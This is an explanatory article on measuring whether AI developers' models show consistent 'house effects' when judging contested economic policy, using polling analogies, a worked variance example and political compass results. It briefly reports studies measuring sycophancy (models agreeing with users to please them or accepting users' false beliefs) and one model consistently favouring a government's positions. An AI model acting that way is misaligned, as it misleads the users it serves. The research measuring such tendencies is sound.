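# Measuring developer house effects in how AI models judge contested economic policy

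## What a house effect is, and why AI developers might have one

A house effect is a stable difference between one source's results and those of other sources measuring the same thing. The term comes from opinion polling, where the "house" is the polling firm. In artificial intelligence, the house is the developer, the organisation that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, and they power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

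People ask AI assistants whether the minimum wage should go up, whether tariffs protect jobs and how much public debt is too much. If one developer's models regularly favoured government action and another's regularly favoured markets, the political slant of the answers would depend on which assistant a person used. Someone who used only one would be unlikely to notice. Pollsters have long dealt with a similar problem, and their experience shows how such differences arise and how hard it is to tell which pollster is off-centre.

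### House effects in opinion polling

Two polling firms that survey the same electorate in the same week seldom publish the same number. Part of the difference is sampling error, which depends on who happened to respond and averages out over many polls. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) attributes another, persistent part to each firm's methods, including whether it interviews people by telephone, face to face or online, how it draws and weights its sample, how it words and orders its questions, and what time of day it conducts interviews. Firms tend to keep the same procedures for commercial reasons, so any bias those procedures produce recurs from poll to poll.

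Weighting alone can change a candidate's lead in a poll by several points. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the expected electorate, and they have to guess what that electorate will look like. In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, Clinton (2024) weighted the same responses to an October 2024 US survey in several defensible ways. Matching the sample to the demographics of the 2020 electorate put Kamala Harris 9.0 points ahead of Donald Trump. Matching it also to the Pew Research Center's figures for party identification cut the lead to 3.9 points, and using Gallup's figures instead cut it to 0.9.

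A house effect does not require a motive. In the 2008 US presidential race, the Democratic-aligned poll Democracy Corps had a house effect of about one point against Barack Obama. Political Arithmetik's *How Pollsters Affect Poll Results* (2008) attributes this to the firm's practice of interviewing likely voters, who typically give somewhat more Republican answers than registered voters or all adults.

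The harder problem is where to put zero. Jackman studied the 2004 Australian federal election, for which five organisations published 66 polls between mid-June and polling day in October. Differences between the firms accounted for 41% of the variation in their estimates. His statistical model treats each poll result as a sum of three parts:

poll result = true support on that day + the firm's house effect + sampling error

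The polls measure only the sum of true support and the house effect. If two points are added to true support on every day and subtracted from every firm's house effect, the model fits the data equally well. Jackman solved this problem by using the election result, in which the governing Coalition took 52.74% of the two-party vote, as a fixed point. The table gives his estimates in percentage points. A positive figure means the firm overstated Coalition support. The last column shifts the estimates so that the five firms average zero, as someone who had only the polls might do.

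| Firm | House effect relative to the election result | House effect relative to the five firms' average |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.8 |

The gaps between firms are identical in both columns, and only the zero point has moved. That shift makes Galaxy, which was almost exactly right, look like the most slanted of the five firms, while Newspoll looks perfectly neutral despite an error of nearly three points.

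Before an election, a house effect describes a firm's position relative to other firms. Compilers of polling averages can choose a better reference than the plain average. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling site, gives more influence to firms with better ratings, which rest partly on their past accuracy, but that method depends on having earlier election results to check polls against. No vote ever settles what share of Americans approved of the president on a given day in June, so Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average*, an analysis of President Trump's approval ratings in 2025, states each firm's house effect relative to the average poll. AI models' opinions on economic policy can't be checked against a vote either. The problem is worse for models because a pollster is at least trying to measure an electorate that exists outside the firm, whereas a model's view on tariffs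 isn't an estimate of what any electorate thinks.

### Developers, models and products

In AI, the source of a house effect could be a single model, a model family or a consumer product. A single model is one trained system at one release, such as Grok 4.3 from xAI. A model family is all the models that one developer has released, across sizes and generations. A consumer product, which is what most people use, is a model together with the company's standing instructions, filters and search tools. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) stresses the distinction between model and product, since a study of one may not describe the other.

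A house effect belongs to the developer, so it should show up across the developer's models. A lean in one release is weak evidence of it, because a developer's next model can answer differently from its last. Timoneda found, for example, that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large collection of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Timoneda notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is. At this stage the developer decides which texts to include and how much weight to give each language or type of document. A collection heavy in economics textbooks might produce different associations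 with the phrase "price controls" than one heavy in campaign material.

Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to prompts. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Timoneda describes a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt and human annotators rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers choose the example responses, the annotators and the rules the annotators follow. These rules have to distinguish political questions that have a right answer from those that are matters of opinion. OpenAI publishes its version as a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution".

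Instruction tuning also generalises from surprisingly few examples. Timoneda cites work in which around 13,000 paired examples, or even 1,000, were enough to make a model follow instructions it had not been trained on. Post-training could therefore change what a model writes about the minimum wage even if none of the examples mention wages.

Choices made after training also affect a model's answers. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer, or another company deploying the model, places before the user's message. The instructions might be to present several perspectives on political questions, and a company can change them without retraining the model. Filters can block a request or alter an answer, and a search tool determines which web pages the model draws on. Developers disclose only part of this process, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced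 a given answer.

Each developer makes its choices in this process separately, which is a reason to expect house effects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly took the opposite side. This makes a developer effect credible in general, although questions about Tibet or the Uyghurs are very different from questions about corporate tax. House effects will probably be small, however, because developers use similar training methods and have access to much of the same text. Differences between models' answers can also have causes other than the developer. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in models' political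 neutrality, and all model-related factors accounted for 12%.

### What makes an economic policy contested

An economic policy is contested if informed people disagree about its likely effects, about which effects matter most, or both. A position on such a policy is intervention-leaning if it favours government action to correct markets, and market-leaning if it favours market outcomes and limited government. The minimum wage is a good example because people disagree both about its effects and about which ones matter most, and the two disagreements are fairly easy to separate.

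The empirical question is what happens to employment, pay and poverty when the legal minimum wage rises. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan economic estimates to the US Congress, has estimated these effects several times. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) examined a bill to raise the federal minimum to $17 an hour by July 2029. Its average estimate was 0.7 million more jobless workers and 0.4 million fewer people in poverty. Maurer (2024), in *Minimum Wage Proposal Would Reduce Poverty but Cost Jobs, CBO Says*, adds that wages could rise for more than 18 million people. Maurer also reports that CBO's median estimate of job losses was lower, at 500,000, because the average reflected a significant possibility of very large losses. These estimates are considerably uncertain. For an earlier proposal of $15 an hour, CBO (2019) gave a two-thirds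 chance that the fall in employment would be between about zero and 3.7 million workers.

Forecasts can't settle the value question of how to weigh lost jobs against higher wages. The Economic Policy Institute's advocacy piece *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* addresses both the empirical question and the value question. It first disputes the 2019 forecast of job losses. It then supports the increase even if the forecast is right, arguing that an overwhelming share of low-wage workers would benefit. An opponent could accept every number in that second argument and still reject the increase because of the harm to those who lose their jobs.

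Economists have argued about whether policy disagreements come more from different predictions or from different values. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, held that disinterested people in Western countries mostly differ over predictions. His example was the minimum wage. Both camps want workers to earn a living wage, but one predicts that a minimum wage law will reduce poverty and the other predicts that it will increase it. If he is right, better evidence should bring the camps together.

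Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested his view and found evidence against it. They surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists at leading US universities, asking for policy opinions, numerical estimates and values. Policy positions were usually more closely related to values than to estimates. On raising the minimum wage, the labour economists averaged 53 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), but their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30, about what an even spread over the whole scale would give. Their median estimate was that a 10% increase in the minimum would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from no effect to a 3% reduction.

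The survey is old, and only 39% of the labour economists replied. Fuchs and colleagues also discuss an objection to its design. Someone who believes that redistribution badly damages the economy may say that equality matters little *because* of that damage, in which case their stated "value" depends partly on a prediction. Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded, but they admitted that it was difficult to devise a test that would settle the point. The distinction between values and predictions is still usable even if the boundary is not perfectly sharp.

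The distinction matters for AI because only one of the two kinds of difference shows that some models are wrong. Suppose one developer's models predict that a given minimum wage increase will destroy a million jobs, and another's predict that it will destroy none. At least one developer's models are wrong, even if nobody can yet say which. (Given CBO's range, a model that presented either figure as settled would also be making a mistake.) Now suppose that both sets of models accept the same forecast, but one recommends the increase and the other advises against it. Neither has to be wrong about any fact. Later employment data could in principle test the predictions, as an election tests polls. No comparable outcome could test the recommendations, so a researcher can only compare them with those of other models or some chosen group of people. A question such as "Should the minimum wage rise?"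 involves both forecasts and priorities, and a bare yes or no does not show which of them led to the answer.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A headline that AI is biased on economics can mean that all models lean the same way, that different developers' models lean differently, or that training choices cause those differences. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

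Comparing developers only with each other cannot reveal a lean they all share. According to *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), late-campaign US polls overstated Democratic margins by an average of 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. If every firm had made exactly the same error, all the house effects relative to the average would have been zero, and the error would have shown up only when the polls were compared with the election results. For language models, the outside reference has to be something like a survey of economists or of the public, and the lean a study reports will depend on which one it picks.

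Strictly speaking, a house effect is a difference between developers. Testing for one requires no outside reference point, but it does require several models from each developer and several ways of asking each question, because a gap between two models may reflect a particular release, a particular prompt or chance.

Comparing finished products cannot establish that training choices cause the differences between them. DeepSeek's answers about China could reflect the text the model learned from, the judgements of annotators or instructions added after training. To separate these, researchers need to change the training and keep everything else fixed, for instance by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Two assistants could disagree about the minimum wage every time, but stop disagreeing once a researcher removes their system prompts. The consistent difference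 would then come from the prompts rather than from training.

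## Separating the developer from the model, the prompt and chance

Suppose researchers ask several AI models about rent control, tariffs and other economic policies, and score every answer from 0 (most market-leaning) to 100 (most intervention-leaning). One of OpenAI's models scores 60 on rent control. OpenAI's models may generally favour intervention, or only this one may. Models from every developer may favour rent control. The question's wording may have encouraged agreement, or the model may by chance have scored higher than it would on a second try. Researchers can separate most of these explanations with a well-planned set of scores, but not with a single score.

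### The parts of a score

The usual method treats each score as a sum:

score = grand mean + developer + model within developer + item + prompt wording + developer-by-item interaction + repeat-to-repeat noise

The approach comes from generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to work out how much of a candidate's mark depends on the examiner, the task and the occasion. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to AI models that grade texts.

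The **grand mean** is the average across all the developers, so it includes any lean that all their models share. The shared part can be large. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' results. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to the models.

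The **developer** term is the house effect, or how far a developer's models as a group lie above or below the grand mean. The **model within developer** term is how far one model departs from its own developer's average. Models are "nested" within developers because each model comes from only one developer. Separating the two terms requires several models from each developer.

The **item** term accounts for some questions drawing more intervention-leaning answers than others from every model. It cancels out when researchers compare developers if all the models answer the same items, but not if some models refuse or skip items that others answer.

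The **prompt wording** term works the same way. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" may produce higher scores than "Is a higher minimum wage a good idea?", but if every model receives both versions, this doesn't distort the comparison unless a wording moves one developer's models more than another's. A fuller equation would include a term for that difference. Wording effects vary in size with the task. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that models' scores on this well-known political questionnaire changed with the phrasing of the prompt but hardly at all with the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words.

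Researchers must also decide which wordings count as the same question. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried several wordings of a multiple-choice knowledge test. Across four of them, prompt-related terms explained only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before reaching an answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded it because changing the answer format changed what the test measured.

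The **developer-by-item interaction** measures how a developer's leaning varies by policy. Suppose a developer's models score 10 points above average on minimum wages and 10 points below average on tariffs. The developer's house effect across the two items is zero, although its models differ from others on both. When this interaction is large, the house effect depends heavily on which policies the researchers asked about.

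Finally, **repeat-to-repeat noise** is the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. In this shortened equation, the noise term also includes everything the other terms leave out, such as one model's unusual response to one item.

As with Jackman's polls, the scores alone do not determine the zero point for the house effects, and here there is no election result to set it. Statisticians therefore require the house effects to sum to zero, so that each measures a developer's difference from the average developer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, applies the same convention to the effects of language, prompt phrasing and answer format.

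### A worked example

In an example with three developers and two models each, all six models answer the same items in the same wordings. The effects of item and wording therefore cancel when the models are compared, and each model has a single average score.

| Developer | Model scores | Developer mean | House effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42, 46 | 44 | −6 |
| B | 50, 58 | 54 | +4 |
| C | 48, 56 | 52 | +2 |

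The grand mean is 50, and each developer's house effect is its distance above or below that mean. The house effects sum to zero, as required, but they depend on which developers are in the study. If the researchers added a fourth developer whose models averaged 70, the grand mean would rise to 55 and B's house effect would change from +4 to −1. B would move from the intervention-leaning side of the average to the market-leaning side without any change in its models' answers. The ten-point gap between A and B would stay the same, so it is safer to report the gaps between developers than their positions relative to the average.

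We need to know how much models from the same developer differ from each other to tell whether these developers really differ or A just happened to release two low-scoring models. The usual calculation compares two "mean squares", which are averages of squared distances.

The squares of the three house effects are 36, 16 and 4, which add up to 56. Each developer has two models, so the sum of squares between developers is twice that, or 112. The house effects must sum to zero, so only two of them can vary freely, and the mean square between developers is 112 divided by two, which is 56.

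The mean square within developers is calculated from each model's distance from its own developer's mean. A's models are 2 points away, and B's and C's are 4 points away. The squares of these six distances add up to 72. Each developer contributes only one independent distance, since its two models lie equally far from their mean, so the mean square is 72 divided by three, or 24.

House effects would vary somewhat even if developers made no difference, because each rests on just two models. Their observed variance is 28. If individual models vary with a variance of 24, the average of two models varies with a variance of 12, so 12 of the 28 is what differences between models would produce on their own. That leaves 16 as the estimated developer variance. The standard formula gives the same answer:

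developer variance = (56 − 24) / 2 = 16

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation between models that lies between developers:

intraclass correlation = 16 / (16 + 24) = 0.40

It is also the expected correlation between the scores of two models from the same developer. If it were zero, knowing who made a model would not help predict its score, and if it were one, all of a developer's models would score the same.

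Six models are far too few to establish a house effect, even with an intraclass correlation as high as 0.40. The F statistic, the ratio of the two mean squares, is 56 / 24 = 2.33. If developers made no difference and model scores were normally distributed, an F at least this large would occur by chance about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). F would have to exceed 9.55 to reach the conventional 5% threshold. The data are compatible with almost any size of house effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the intraclass correlation runs from zero to 0.98.

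A permutation test reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. If the developer makes no difference, the six scores could equally well have fallen into any three pairs. There are 15 ways to pair them:

6! / (2! × 2! × 2! × 3!) = 720 / 48 = 15

The test calculates F for all 15 pairings and counts how many give a value at least as large as the real pairing's. Four do, including the real pairing, so p = 4/15, or about 0.27. The other three all pair 56 with 58.

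With only 15 possible groupings, the test could never have reached the 5% threshold. The clearest possible result with these scores would be one developer with 42 and 46, another with 48 and 50, and the third with 56 and 58. Even then, p would be 1/15, or about 0.067. The F test would give 0.017 for the same data, but it assumes a normal distribution, and six scores are too few to check that. Adding a fourth developer with two models would raise the number of groupings to 105. Adding a third model from each of the original three developers instead would raise it to 280.

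Neither test shows that A, B and C are alike. The best estimate is still that A's models score ten points below B's, but the data are too sparse to tell whether the next models they release would differ in the same way. The permutation test also assumes that the models are interchangeable apart from their developer, whereas real models also differ in size and release date.

### Why more questions do not add developers

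Researchers can ask a model another 1,000 questions cheaply, but only developers can release more models. Researchers with too few models may therefore rely too much on collecting more answers.

Suppose each score in the example is the average of 1,000 answers, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, or a variance of 900. The variance of a score due to chance is then 900/1,000, or 0.9. So 0.9 of the within-developer variance of 24 comes from the limited number of answers, and the remaining 23.1 comes from lasting differences between models.

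Asking each model 1,000 more questions would halve the sampling variance from 0.9 to 0.45 but leave the variance between a developer's models at 23.1. The standard error of a developer's mean would therefore fall only from 3.46 points to 3.43. The study would still have three developers, six models and 15 pairings. Adding two more models per developer instead would cut the standard error to 2.45 points, provided the new models vary about as much as the old ones.

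Suppose an analyst ignores which model gave each answer and treats each developer's 2,000 answers as independent. The standard error of the gap between A and B would then be about 0.96 points, so a ten-point gap would look overwhelming, at more than ten standard errors. The correct standard error is 4.9 points, which makes the gap about two standard errors. With so few models, the gap would need to be about 3.2 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

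The mistake arises because answers from the same model share whatever is peculiar to that model. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview many people in the same village, and they measure it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per model − 1) × share of the answer variance that belongs to the model

In the example that share is only 23.1 / 923.1, or 2.5%. But even a slight similarity between answers matters when there are many of them. With 1,000 answers per model, the design effect is 26, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √26, or 5.1.

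Guides for psychologists who experiment on language models give the same warning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model can be independent draws from it without being independent in the way different people's answers are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, not the total number of answers.

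Repeating the same questions helps even less than asking new ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The extra runs added little information because a model passed all five or failed all five about 80% of the time. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for a typical model's score by 14%, and by 23% at most. Counting every run as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. These figures come from coding tasks at a fairly low randomness setting, and opinions on tariffs might vary more between runs. Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs per question, because a single run can't be used to estimate the noise.

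A larger sample can make a confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing used AI judges to decide which of two chatbot answers was better, and built 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt wording. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons they came reasonably close, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, which differed from the average across all judges and wordings.

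Kishore uses simulated data, in which three models grade 120 short texts, to show that effort is better spent on varying the model and prompt than on repeating the same call. The reliability coefficient would equal 1 if other acceptable prompts and models ranked the texts identically. One call to one model with one prompt gives 0.74. Five repeats of that call raise the coefficient only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

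The same simulation shows how little we can learn about models in general from a few of them. Its 7,200 ratings are enough to estimate the run-to-run variance precisely, with a confidence interval from 0.104 to 0.112. But the ratings come from only three models, so the interval for the variance between models is much wider, from 0.020 to 4.136.

The appropriate margin of error also depends on what the researchers want to conclude. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance across all similar questions. An estimate for all similar questions has a larger margin of error, because a different selection of questions might have produced a different score.

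Researchers also have to choose whether to treat the models as fixed or as a random sample. Messing treats them as fixed, arguing that people usually pick particular judge models on purpose and do not mean to generalise to others. Kishore recommends treating them as a random sample if the conclusion is about capable models in general. With four prompts and three models, treating the models as fixed raises Kishore's reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three models.

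It makes sense to treat developers as fixed, since a study of house effects is usually meant to describe the developers it names. Their models should be treated as a sample, because a house effect is supposed to extend to models the study did not test. Someone who only wants to know whether two particular assistants differ today can treat those two as fixed and ask them as many questions as possible, but the result will apply only to them.

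### One model per developer

The largest study of this kind to touch on economic policy tested only one model from each developer. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models to rate transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions about their results. Large US companies in the S&P 500 index held the calls in 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model rated every transcript on 13 measures, including the managers' optimism, their uncertainty about the future and the company's exposure to political risk.

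Because every model rated every transcript, Boustanifar and Mansouri could divide the variation in scores into three parts. The transcript part comes from differences between calls that show up consistently across the models' scores. The provider part comes from some models giving consistently higher or lower scores than others. The residual is everything else, including an unusual score from one model for a particular call. The table gives the percentages for four of the measures and the average for all 13.

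| Measure | Transcript | Provider | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| Political risk | 47.9 | 4.9 | 47.2 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.9 |
| Integrity | 12.8 | 58.8 | 28.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 34.4 | 33.4 | 32.2 |

On average, only about a third of the variation reflected differences between the calls. Ambiguity in the calls alone does not seem to explain the models' disagreement, since financial analysts' forecasts were no more dispersed after calls on which the models disagreed. Differences in how recent the models' training data were did not explain it either.

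The study cannot show that the 33.4% is a house effect, because it tested only one model per developer. OpenAI's was GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's was Claude 3 Haiku and Alibaba's was a small version of Qwen 2.5. All seven were low-cost models, which suits researchers who need hundreds of thousands of ratings. With this design, no calculation can separate the developer's effect from the model's. If Claude 3 Haiku rates managers as unusually uncertain, Anthropic's other models may do so too, or Haiku may be the exception. Similarly, if A, B and C in the worked example had only one score each, there would be no within-developer mean square and therefore no F statistic.

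The residual also combines several terms, including a model's consistent reaction to a type of call and run-to-run noise. The study cannot separate these two because each model rated each transcript only once per measure, at the setting that minimises randomness.

Political risk is the measure closest to economic policy, since the instructions list tariffs, trade restrictions and policy uncertainty as examples. Its provider share of 4.9% understates the differences between models because it excludes two of the seven. The Anthropic and Alibaba models scored more than 99% of the calls exactly zero, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. Boustanifar and Mansouri dropped the two near-constant series because they carried no information about differences between calls. That is reasonable for ranking companies, but it removes one of the clearest differences between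 the models.

The models may be disagreeing about what counts as political. In a November 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effects of import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 out of 1 and cited the tariff discussion. Alibaba's model mentioned the same discussion but scored the risk at zero. Both models found the relevant passage, so they differed in how they classified tariffs. A model can classify a tariff as a political risk without supporting or opposing tariffs, so even a proven house effect here would not be a policy leaning.

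Boustanifar and Mansouri also tried newer models from two developers on 250 of the calls. The rank correlation between the OpenAI and Google models barely changed for sentiment, from 0.91 to 0.92, but it rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers and from 0.37 to 0.61 for a count of specific details such as names and dates. Some of the original disagreement was therefore specific to that generation of models. Having two models from each developer is a start towards testing for a house effect, but the reported correlations compare the two developers at each date. Evidence for a house effect would require each developer's new model to resemble its own predecessor more than the competitor's model.

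### Eighteen models from six developers

A study with several models per developer can address the question directly. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions of behaviour. Most are general habits, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each item is a scenario of two to four sentences with a blank, which the model fills from five options that span a scale. Other blanks are decoys, so that the model is less likely to recognise what the test measures.

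Six developers form 15 pairs, so 18 dimensions allow up to 270 comparisons. Bosnjakovic reports 230, of which 79, or about a third, met both of the study's criteria for a difference. Two of the dimensions concern economic inequality, and 8 pairs met the criteria on one and 5 on the other. This is some evidence that developers' models differ on an economic subject, but coverage for these two dimensions was only 23–41% outside Meta. If the missing items differ from one developer to another, the item term no longer cancels, and differences in coverage can look like differences in opinion.

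In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four developers, Google's Gemini models averaged 4.03 and Anthropic's Claude models 3.66 on a five-point scale of how strongly they framed inequality as a moral crisis. The p-value for differences among the four developers was about 0.00000003. But such tests pool the answers from each developer's models, and they can produce tiny p-values from a handful of models for the reason given above. Bosnjakovic calls the pooled p-values in the current version "optimistic".

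The earlier version also reports intraclass correlations between 0.005 and 0.040 for six of its dimensions, all of them statistically significant. These are not comparable with the 0.40 in the worked example, because they measure the developer's share of the variation between single answers, most of which comes from differences between items or is unexplained. The 0.40 is the developer's share of the variation between models' average scores, after the differences between items have cancelled out. A developer can account for 1% of the variation between answers and still account for much of the difference between models. The statistical model used in the earlier version has terms for the developer and the item but none for the individual model, so the figures can't be used to tell whether a developer's models resemble one another.

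The main result of the current version is about consistency across dimensions. Bosnjakovic classes 14 of them as having a "deficiency" at one end of the scale, such as giving in to a user's false belief. Developers came in a similar order on these 14. The measure of agreement is Kendall's W, which is 1 when the order is identical every time and close to 0 when a large number of rankings have nothing in common. Here it was 0.527 (p = 0.000006), equivalent to an average correlation of 0.49 between the rankings on any two dimensions. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14, and Meta came fifth on 10. (The p-value matches a ranking of five developers, so the calculation seems to leave out one of the six.)

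On dimensions that measure a direction of opinion, where neither end is correct, W was 0.289 (p = 0.48). Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ reliably in their resistance to defined failures but "not in ideological lean". This would be an important negative result for a study of economic policy, but the evidence for it is weak because the calculation used only three dimensions. With three rankings, W averages about 0.33 by chance, and even a value of 0.527, the same as for the deficiencies, would have given a p-value of about 0.18.

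W also depends on the direction of the scales. One end of a deficiency dimension is worse by definition, so all 14 rankings can run from better to worse. An opinion scale can run either way. One dimension in the earlier version measures how optimistic models are about humanity's future with AI, but it could just as well have measured pessimism. Reversing one of three scales changes W even if every model's answers stay the same. There is also no reason to expect developers to fall in the same order on unrelated opinions. A developer's models could consistently lean towards intervention on inequality and optimism about AI, and both would be house effects. The results for the separate inequality dimensions are therefore more relevant here than W, despite their patchy coverage.

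The agreement on the deficiencies also depends partly on a single model. Much of Meta's low position comes from a Llama model that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Anthropic's models were within 0.05 to 0.22 points of one another. The worked example assumes that models vary by the same amount at every developer, which is not true here, so a pooled figure would overstate the variation among Anthropic's models and understate it among Meta's. Bosnjakovic found that models from the same developer differed about as much as developers did, and advises auditors to test the specific model in use and treat the developer's record only as a starting point.

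Newer models also did better, scoring lower on the deficiencies than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons across four changes of generation. The order of the developers persisted despite this trend, which supports a developer effect, but a developer whose models in the study are newer will still look better than it should. The test's design also affected the results. When Bosnjakovic removed the decoy blanks from one dimension in the earlier version, the number of significant differences between pairs of models rose from 8 to 18. Each model answered only once, at the least random setting, so the study doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary when the test is repeated.

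Someone also has to decide what counts as a deficiency. In this study, the author defined the dimensions and fixed the scoring before testing any model. AI models wrote the scenarios, and others decided which were good enough to use. Few people would object to some of the dimensions, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that accepts a user's factual mistakes. Others are harder to separate from politics. "Status-quo legitimization", for example, means treating existing institutions as naturally legitimate and alternatives as unrealistic. A model that calls a proposal for nationwide price controls unrealistic might score badly on this dimension, even though many economists would agree with it.

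"False balance" means presenting two sides as equal when the evidence favours one. To apply the term to the minimum wage, a grader must first judge how one-sided the evidence is. The CBO's forecast for the $15 proposal ranges from negligible to very large job losses, so an answer that treated both as plausible would report the forecast accurately. A grader who considered the matter settled in either direction would mark the same answer as deficient.

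## Political compass tests and voting questionnaires

Much of the evidence on AI models' political leanings comes from questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that dates from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents rate each one on a four-point Likert scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website gives them two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. A negative economic score is roughly intervention-leaning and a positive one roughly market-leaning.

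### From answers to an economic score

The website does not publish its scoring rule, but anyone can submit answers and see the result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the rule from 372 random sets of answers. It estimated the weight of each answer from 322 of the sets, and those weights predicted the official scores for the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

Only 18 of the statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. The remaining one, on whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. Both scores have the same 20-point range, so each economic answer counts for more. Changing an answer from one end of the scale to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. Five such changes could move a model's economic score by more than a quarter of its range. If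 a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for its social score.

The test also includes few contested economic policies. It covers taxes on the rich, protectionism, and whether inflation matters more than unemployment, but not minimum wages, rent control or public debt. Some of its statements about the economy don't concern policy. One is that it's regrettable that drinking water has become a bottled, branded product. A model's answer to that may reveal something about its values, but it reveals very little about what the model would write if someone asked whether a tariff would raise prices.

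Scores near zero are especially hard to interpret. If researchers shuffle the answer options, a model that always picks the first one will average zero, as will a model that guesses. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it barely responds to the content of the statements. Zero is also not the position of the average voter, which differs between countries and has probably changed since 2001.

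### Do one developer's models sit together?

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave the political compass test to 14 early models and found models in all four quadrants. Their economic scores were mostly small, averaging 0.87 points from zero, compared with 2.97 for their social scores. Models from the same developer sometimes disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-2 supported taxing the rich, while two versions of its successor, GPT-3, opposed it.

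The results became more uniform once developers began training models as assistants. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) tested 24 models, 23 of which were left of centre according to *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025). *POW* also tested 27 models using a less direct method. Each model wrote a short essay on every compass statement, and GPT-3.5 rated how far the essay agreed with the statement. The main aim was to map each model's "Overton window", the range of positions it would argue for when told to adopt an extreme political persona. But the study also lists each model's position without a persona and groups the models by provider, so it can serve as a test for house effects. The table shows the economic scores for every provider with more than one model.

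| Developer | Economic scores of its models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | −3.6, −3.2, −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.4, 0.4, −6.9 | −2.0 |
| Cohere | 1.4, −0.4, −4.3 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek | −0.5, −1.4, −0.7, −4.6 | −1.8 |
| Google | −6.6, −2.3, −1.9, −5.1, −5.7 | −4.3 |
| Meta | −2.0, −4.6, −6.4 | −4.3 |
| OpenAI | −3.0, −0.6, −0.7, −0.4, −6.2 | −2.2 |

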